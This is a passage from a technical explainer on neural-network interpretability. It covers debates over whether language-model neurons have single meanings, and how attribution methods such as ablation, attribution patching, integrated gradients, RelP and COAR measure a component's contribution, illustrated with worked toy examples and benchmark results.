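In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a long essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence in *Zoom In*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article about the essay, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* had explicitly ruled out such a shared property. Experiments could help decide between the two readings. If the V matters, a plain V should excite the neuron to some extent, and removing the V from a picture of a car should lower the activation. This reading would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

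Cammarata argues that, in the car circuit, no later neuron combines the dog neurons to recover the car. In the four-neuron example, this would be like a car turning on neurons 1 and 3 when nothing computes a₁ + a₃ − 1. The network would then not be using the pair to store anything. The car circuit was the only such circuit that he and his colleagues had published, and he knows of no other in anyone else's work.

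He also went back to the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames this on the network's architecture and the weak tools they used to study it. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among more specialised neurons.

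The smaller versions are probably the most important evidence against superposition in this network. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated things to share them, the smallest networks should have the most arbitrary combinations. Cammarata found coarser categories instead. This finding depends on someone judging that a neuron's subjects belong together, and people can be generous when they judge this.

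For language models, Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

The 2023 project in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its loosest measure. The two figures come from different models, methods and standards, so the difference between them does not show how much easier neurons have become to interpret.

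Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one subject during training and then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find no "iy" in "do it yourself" and might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

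*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata, who presents the essay as a working hypothesis, accepts that some readers have taken it too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

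Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, and both could be roughly right. A person could know the main function of every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce a proof or a joke.

### Predicting neurons in a larger model

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs (the experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. The chosen experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons in total.

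The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in every layer to zero but left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

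Most other directions would almost certainly fail this test. If a random rotation, which loses no information, replaced a token's 4,096 activations with 4,096 mixtures of them, the new values would follow a bell curve. The strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the total squared size, so removing the rest would discard most of what the layer had computed. Neurons are therefore special directions in this sense. But sparse activity does not rule out superposition, because each concept could activate its own combination of ten neurons out of 4,096. Nearly all neurons would be inactive on any given token, but each could still belong to many unrelated combinations.

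It may be enough for a description to explain a neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These ranges cover many more examples than the usual set of top-activating ones, since 3% of a million tokens is 30,000.

The second part of the study looks at what neurons do within circuits. For many of a neuron's activations, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode accounting for the overwhelming majority of the causal effect. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

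The study includes baselines that replace single neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Clustering might find a few tidy groups for almost any direction, just as people saw patterns in BERT's random directions. So a small number of modes is a reason to prefer neurons only if random directions take more modes to describe.

Finally, the researchers had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when half the passages were ones where the neuron fired and half were random text. A description can score well on such a test and still have low precision in ordinary text if the neuron rarely fires.

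A stricter test uses the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place:

recovery = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that any simulation could undo

On average, the simulated activations undid 73% of the reversible increase in loss caused by ablating a neuron. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.12 on some passages, and that at most 0.10 of this can be undone. If the simulated activations reduce the increase to 0.047, they have undone 0.073, which is 73% of the maximum but only 61% of the original increase. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to mistakes that affect the model's output. However, it covers only strong activations and doesn't show whether replacing thousands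 of neurons at once would work as well.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions name something that excites the neurons, but this test would not reveal what a description leaves out, such as the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes.

### How many neurons does a token need?

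Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including 17 "dense" models, which have no experts. It looked for the fewest neurons each model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed per token was about 20 times as high. The same happened, to different degrees, in all four dense families:

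| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether models become "cleaner" with size therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or their number. The number matters more for a full account of how a model chose one token, because nobody could read 286,000 descriptions for each one. An account of a single behaviour can be much shorter, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features.

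Part of the increase could come from how the study sets its limit. Larger models usually have lower losses, so 2.9% is a smaller absolute change for them. The limit lets the loss rise by 0.087 in a model with a loss of 3, but by only 0.058 in a model with a loss of 2. This makes the test somewhat stricter for large models, though it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire used. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts gives the published share of 7.8%. If one also counts the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, including those of the shared expert, it could keep as few as 12% without exceeding the same limit. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original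 figure suggests.

The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will fire mostly on legal text whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens that their expert received. They looked almost as selective when it sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there.

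These counts don't show whether a neuron has one meaning or several. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token, each with a clear description, or only 100 that nobody can interpret.

### One output for several triggers

A neuron with unrelated triggers might still have a consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap argue for this in their November 2026 study of what neurons contribute to the output, where they answer three common objections to studying neurons.

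The first objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap accept this, and their "John" neuron is an example, but they ask whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. Suppose the output vector of our Texan neuron were a mixture of "Austin" and "violin". Whenever the neuron fired on "Dallas", it would also make "violin" more likely, and other neurons would have to cancel this out. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

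This figure is far lower than one would expect if neurons' outputs were arbitrary mixtures. But it depends partly on the J-lens, which could miss a second concept that is hard to express in one word.

The second objection is that the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, so the same output would mean different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, a description of a neuron's output doesn't need to specify which later layer will use that output.

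The third objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This seems partly right, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For "the capital of Texas is Austin", they might represent Texas, state capitals and Austin. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable, although describing only one of them would give only part of the explanation.

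These findings do not directly contradict *Zoom In*, because *Zoom In* was mostly about what makes a neuron fire. The "John" neuron has at least two meanings if described by its triggers, but one if described by its effect.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition could also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress.

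Space is much scarcer in the residual stream than among the neurons within a layer, because each layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all add their output vectors to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates. That is 112 neurons per coordinate, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

Linsefors gives three other reasons:

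- Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, like the false detections when a cat and a ladder appear together.
- A network could use some of its capacity to correct these errors, but this would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons. Superposition would lead one to expect more.

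A result from a toy model also fits her view. An earlier study had trained a network that appeared to compute 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons, which would be superposition in the neurons themselves. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this to the training set-up, which unintentionally mixed the network's inputs together in the answers it had to learn. The network seemed to do better with more mixing, and its advantage disappeared without any. This removes one apparent example of neurons computing in superposition but doesn't prove that they can't.

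Each neuron could have a single meaning even though language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, because a fact doesn't need its own neuron. Suppose a model has one neuron for each of the 50 American states, which promotes the names of that state's capital, largest city and governor. Three more neurons promote all capitals, all largest cities and all governors, respectively. When the neurons for Texas and for capitals are both active, "Austin" gets a contribution from both, while "Houston" and "Sacramento" each get a contribution from only one. These 53 neurons store 150 facts, and each neuron has a subject that can be described in a few words. Shone and Dunlap also report that several related neurons contribute to one fact.

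If Linsefors is right, researchers could describe neurons individually and still have trouble interpreting the connections between them, because two unrelated neurons may appear connected when their vectors overlap in the crowded residual stream. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem for features, though they disagree with her about neurons.

### What counts as one thing?

Some of the disagreement is about definitions and would remain even if everyone had the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not it makes sense to people. By this definition, a network could have a single concept that covers both cats and cars. Yet the survey calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated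 from a human point of view. A neuron that responds to cats and cars might therefore have one meaning by the survey's definition of a concept and two by its definition of polysemantic.

Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% depends on several such choices, including whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing and how weak an activation must be to ignore it. When he considers only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. Counting poles rather than neurons also matters. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on both sides (0.9 × 0.9). Even these neurons may have two jobs, one for each pole, unless the poles are opposite ends of a single contrast, such as Texan and Californian cities.

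Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping activations according to the circuits that produce and use them, and treating the similarity of the texts as secondary. This definition is reasonable for studying what a neuron computes, but it can give a different answer from one based on subject matter. If two unrelated topics reach a neuron through the same earlier neurons and have the same effect, they form one mode. Someone searching for every neuron that fires on medical text would still want to know about both topics.

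Other disagreements are about facts that experiments could settle. Researchers can test whether a plain V excites the cat-and-car neuron, or whether a later neuron recovers the car from the dog neurons. An incomplete tool can also make a neuron seem polysemantic. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

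Retraining a network from a different random start could help distinguish superposition from recursive generalization. If unrelated concepts share a neuron only because they don't interfere, the new network should combine different ones. If neurons spread to neighbouring subjects, the same kinds of combination should reappear. Researchers can also save copies of a network during training and check whether a neuron spread from one subject to the next, as in the "do it yourself" example.

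Judging whether two subjects are related is harder, because people can connect almost anything through enough intermediate steps, and people in the BERT study saw patterns even in randomly chosen sentences. A fairer test would give raters pairs of triggers, some from the same neuron and others from two different neurons, without telling them which were which. If raters found the same-neuron pairs related much more often, this would support Cammarata's account, however many meanings one assigned to each neuron. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could include this comparison.

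## How is a component's contribution to an output measured?

An attribution score is a number that expresses how much a component contributed to a particular output. For example, it can express how much a neuron contributed to the model's answer to the question about Dallas, which can't be determined just from knowing that the neuron fires on Texan cities and promotes "Austin". To compute the score, a researcher needs a metric and a baseline. The metric, m, reduces the model's output to one number. A common choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento". The baseline is the activation the component would have if it weren't making its usual contribution. It may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same question about Fresno. In the formulas below, a is the component's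 actual activation and a′ is its baseline.

### Replacing one component

The simplest method is to ablate the component, using the chosen baseline, and see how the metric changes:

ablation effect = m(a) − m(a′)

If replacing a component's activation with a baseline value lowers the logit difference from 5 to 3, the component's effect is 2. Researchers call this activation patching when the baseline comes from a counterfactual prompt. Later layers respond to the replacement, so the effect includes every route from the component to the output. Each component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

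Direct logit attribution needs no extra runs. It covers only what a neuron adds straight to a token's logit:

direct contribution = a · (w_out · u)

Here u is the token's unembedding vector. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the neuron contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 logits. For an attention head, the head's whole output vector replaces a · w_out. The result is exact for the direct route if one treats the model's final rescaling as fixed. But like vocabulary projection, it leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output, so a neuron that fires only at the position of "Dallas" makes no direct contribution to the answer.

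### Estimating every effect at once

The gradient ∂m/∂a measures how fast the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all components in a single backward pass. Activation times gradient turns them into scores with a baseline of zero:

score = a · ∂m/∂a

Attribution patching does the same for any other baseline:

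score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Both formulas assume that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′.

This assumption fails badly when an attention head is saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 higher before the softmax, so it gets 99.3% of the attention. On the counterfactual prompt, its score is 5 lower and it gets 0.7%. Its attention falls by almost 99 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of less than 7 because the softmax is nearly flat at 99.3%. Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

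They found that a second kind of error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.05, and the component looks unimportant. To correct this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect prevents the cancellation.

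Even with these corrections, Kramár and colleagues use the scores mainly to shortlist components, which they then check with real activation patching. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect they could have missed.

### Joint causes and backups

Even exact ablation can mislead when components work together. Take two neurons in the same layer with activations a = b = 1 and baselines of 0, and suppose the metric is

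m = max(0, a + b − 1)

With both neurons active, m is 1. Ablating either one reduces m to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. The gradient for each is also 1, so activation times gradient gives the same result. With either method, the two neurons' scores add up to 2, twice the output they are meant to explain.

Now suppose the metric is

m = min(1, a + b)

Again m is 1, but either neuron alone is enough. Ablating one changes nothing, and the gradient is 0 because m stays constant once a + b exceeds 1. Both methods therefore give each neuron a score of 0, but ablating both reduces m to 0, so a researcher who removed every component with a score of 0 would lose the output. In general, when an output needs several components at once, their scores can add up to more than the output, and when components can substitute for each other, all of them can look irrelevant.

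Integrated gradients deals with this by moving all the activations together from their baselines to their actual values in small steps, and averaging the gradient along the way:

score = (a − a′) · average of ∂m/∂a along the path

In the first case, the gradient is 0 until both activations reach 0.5 and 1 after that. In the second case, it is 1 until that point and 0 after it. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so each neuron scores 0.5. The scores add up to the output of 1, a property called completeness.

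A complete method can give a neuron a score of 0.5 both when ablating it would destroy the output, as in the first case, and when ablating it would change nothing, as in the second. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to certain changes. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function.

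### Integrated gradients inside a network

Integrated gradients was originally a method for scoring a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal components in several ways. Neuron conductance moves the input from the counterfactual prompt to the real one in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the amount the neuron's activation has just changed, and it adds up the results:

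conductance = Σ ∂m/∂a · (change in a at this step)

A common variant, IG-inputs, uses the same path but multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change. In an appendix to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues point out that this is accurate only if the activation changes at a roughly even rate. Suppose a neuron's activation, a, stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises evenly to 1, and the metric is m = a². The metric rises by 1, and conductance gives the neuron the same score. The gradient, 2a, averages 0 over the first half and 1 over the second, so IG-inputs gives a score of 0.5.

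Another variant, IG-activations, moves the activations instead of the input. The result depends on how many activations move at once. If only one neuron's activation is moved and the others change in response, the integral is m(a) − m(a′), which is the ablation effect. In the two toy cases, the scores would again be 1 and 0 instead of 0.5.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Averaging over many steps takes many backward passes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, need only one. They use layerwise relevance propagation, the technique that R-lens also borrows, to replace the ordinary gradient:

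score = (a − a′) · ∂m_frozen/∂a

RelP creates the frozen version of the model by running the prompt normally, then holding certain quantities constant during the backward pass: the attention weights, the number the model divides by when it rescales the stream, and part of each activation function. For example, SiLU(z) is z times a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor fixed. SiLU reaches its minimum at z ≈ −1.28, where its output is about −0.28 but its ordinary gradient is 0, so activation times gradient measures z's contribution as 0. With the factor frozen at about 0.22, the measured contribution is about −0.28, which is the full output.

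Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two numbers. If the gate gives 3 and the other factor is 4, the product is 12. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total. RelP halves both scores to 6, so they add up to 12. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule, RelP's scores are complete in transformers such as Llama, without averaging over steps.

RelP doesn't solve the problem of joint causes and backups. In the toy cases, the functions are already made of straight lines, so freezing has no effect and the scores are still 1 and 0. They remain complete only if one also gives the constant in each formula a score, −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Freezing the attention weights also means that a component's score leaves out its effect on where a head attends.

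To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its scores with those from activation patching in eight language models. They used 100 pairs of prompts like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". In the paired prompt, the two names trade roles. RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did in all eight models, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. These results are for whole MLP layers rather than single neurons. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on neurons in a subject-verb agreement task, and RelP did better.

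### Learning scores from random ablations

Another approach is to ablate many random groups of components and look for scores that predict the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for "component attribution via regression". For a given input, it fits

m ≈ constant + sum of the scores of all components left intact

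by ordinary linear regression. It needs no gradients, only a large number of forward passes. For ResNet-50, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters. The researchers ran the network 100,000 times, each time setting the weights of a random 5% of the filters to zero. Their metric was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

They then tested how well the scores predicted the effect of ablating new random groups of the same size. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best alternative, which ablates each filter separately and adds up the effects. Neuron conductance did poorly on all three image classifiers. The comparison favours COAR because it was trained on the same kind of ablation used in the test. But its accuracy fell only slowly as the test groups got larger. On a smaller classifier, the correlation was 0.74 for groups of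 10%, the size used in training, and 0.68 for groups of 15%.

The share of components ablated at once affects what COAR's scores mean. If the two toy neurons were each ablated independently half the time, regression would give each a score of 0.5 in both cases, as integrated gradients does. If each were ablated only 5% of the time, the scores would be 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, close to the effects of ablating each neuron separately. A neuron's backup would rarely be ablated along with it, so COAR's advantage on ResNet-50 doesn't mean that it would detect a pair of backups.

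### When the network compensates

In the toy example, the backup neuron is active even before the ablation. Language models can also compensate for an ablation by changing what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer causes another to make up for part of the effect. This happens even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage such compensation. The study also found that late MLP layers tend to push down the logit of the most likely token. If an ablation lowers that logit and these layers then push it down less, the measured drop will be smaller than the ablated component's contribution.

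Some of this self-repair comes from the rescaling before the unembedding. Suppose the components' contributions to the logit of "Austin" add up to 100 before rescaling, and the model divides by the size of the stream, 10, to get a logit of 10. One head accounts for 20 of the 100, or 2 of the final 10. Removing it lowers the total to 80 but also shrinks the stream to, say, 9.3, so the logit is 80/9.3, or about 8.6. The logit falls by about 1.4 instead of 2, even though no other component has changed its output.

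*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, on the tokens where that effect was largest. The figure is rough because self-repair varies so much between tokens that the researchers had to cap the percentages at 0 and 100.

Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component did little in the normal run. A researcher can compare the ablation effect with the component's direct logit attribution, which is measured in the normal run, before anything has compensated. If a head directly contributes 2 logits but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, either other parts of the network compensated or the head also had negative indirect effects. RelP excludes the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling in normalization layers, since it treats the divisor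 as fixed.

### The baseline changes the answer

The invented neuron for Texan cities has an activation of 11.8 on "Dallas" and −11.8 on "Fresno". Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of "Austin", whatever the level, and that "Houston" gives the same activation as "Dallas". The neuron's score on the Dallas question then depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Change in activation | Score |
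|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| The question about Fresno | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| The question about Houston | 0 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct, but they depend on the comparison. The Fresno baseline isolates the difference between Texas and California, while the neuron contributes nothing to the difference between two cities in the same state, which the Houston baseline isolates. Similarly, a neuron that fires on the word "capital" scores 0 with Fresno as the baseline because both prompts contain the word, even though ablating the neuron to zero might make the model answer with the name of a state.

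Counterfactual prompts avoid the main drawback of a zero baseline because the replacement activation is one the model really produces. But much ordinary text has no natural counterpart, and for such text Arora and colleagues used a baseline of zero. Shah and colleagues add that ablation doesn't remove a component from the network, so the score measures how the rest of the network responds to the replacement value.

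### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared attribution methods on four language models. The tasks were choosing the right name, as in the prompt about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts of the model and gives all the others their activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then computes

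faithfulness = (m(kept parts) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

A faithfulness of 1 means the kept parts produce the same logit difference as the full model. The researchers measure faithfulness while keeping different fractions of the model, from 0.1% to 100%, and summarize the results with two scores. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so lower is better, and CPR is the average faithfulness, so higher is better.

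Integrated gradients with IG-inputs did best on average on both summaries. The table shows the average CMD for Llama 3.1 8B, including the RelP result that Arora and colleagues added later. Most of the methods score the connections between components, which makes it possible to keep much less of the model.

| Method | What it scores | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | connections | 0.08 |
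| IG-inputs | connections | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | connections | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | whole components | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | whole components | 0.45 |
| Random scores | connections | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but on this model its average is no better than plain attribution patching's. The components here are attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the ranking may differ for neurons.

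Activation patching itself did not always do best, even though the other methods were designed to approximate it. On the task with names, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small, the best result, but 0.49 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, where IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when thousands are replaced together, as in the toy cases.

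Scores based on counterfactual prompts did better than scores based on averages. For GPT-2 Small on the names task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 with averages. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to test the scores, which favours methods that use them. The researchers also checked the scores on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. There, attribution patching did slightly better with averages. The chance that a connection in the circuit outranked one outside it was 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with counterfactual prompts.

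Later entrants improved on these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on the benchmark, the most effective approaches included combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. By September 2026, the leading method was MAttr, which Arora and colleagues introduced in *Matryoshka attribution*. It learns one score for each component by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random number k of components to keep, and gives each component a weight

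weight = σ(score + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant c makes the weights add up to k. Each component's output is then a mixture of its normal value, in proportion to the weight, and its value from the counterfactual prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because k keeps changing, the scores have to produce a ranking that works for small and large circuits alike.

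MAttr's average CPR on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, so a score of 5.6 means that the kept parts favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a method leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low values at others, and that CPR gives most weight to large circuits. They also designed a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. On that measure, MAttr beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came close behind for others.

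The weaker gradient-based methods' rankings of components differed from MAttr's much more for MLP layers than for attention heads. Attribution patching in GPT-2 Large also failed on MLP outputs, so researchers who study neurons have particular reason to check gradient-based scores with real ablations.

### Knowledge neurons

A neuron with a high score doesn't necessarily store whatever the prompt was about. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used the probability of the right answer as the metric. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, moving its activation from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps. As written, their formula moves only one neuron at a time, so without the approximation error from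 using 20 steps, the score would equal the fall in probability from ablating that neuron.

For each wording of a fact, the researchers selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only those that recurred in most of the wordings, since a neuron that responds to a particular phrase should drop out when the phrase changes. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share of wordings until the average was between two and five.

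Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons with high activations, zeroing them reduced the probability by only 1.5%. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no knowledge neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Both neurons looked as localised as the neurons for facts and were in the same upper layers. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural in at most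 5.2% of cases.

This is consistent with the earlier result. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60, a fall of 29% leaves it at 0.43, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word. It does count against the idea that a fact or a grammatical rule is stored in a handful of neurons, because the model can usually work without them. But it doesn't prove that those neurons are unimportant, since others may compensate for their loss.

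The plural neuron's effects also did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Zeroing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than knowledge of grammar or facts. The attribution score alone could not have shown this, because a neuron for grammatical number and one for common word pairs could score the same on "these horses".

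The same problem arises with the Dallas question. A neuron that responds to Texan cities, one that responds to the word "capital" and one that promotes city names in general could each add 1.2 to the logit of "Austin". To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare their scores across prompts, for instance by replacing Dallas with Fresno or asking for the governor instead of the capital. Even when a score is useful, researchers may not know what the component responds to. Shah and colleagues used COAR to choose eight filters in ResNet-50 and ablated them, which reduced the network's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy. The filters might respond to wire, to diamond shapes or to whatever usually stands behind a fence.

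## How do descriptions, attribution scores and circuits compare on the same behaviour?

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from the city to the state and from the state to its capital. Neither a neuron's description nor its attribution score shows which step the model used the neuron for. Showing that requires a circuit, which is a small set of components and the connections between them. Researchers have applied all three methods to this question, so it is a good case for comparing them.

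### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test a circuit with the same faithfulness ratio as Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, here replacing every component outside the circuit with its average over a dataset:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. Another test averages out the circuit and leaves everything else intact:

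completeness = (m(all but C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Circuit completeness is also a different property from the completeness of attribution scores.

Suppose the logit of "Austin" is 5 higher than that of "Sacramento" in the full model, and 1 higher when every component is set to its average value. If the difference is 4.6 when only the circuit is left intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the difference is 1.2 when only the circuit is set to its average values, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

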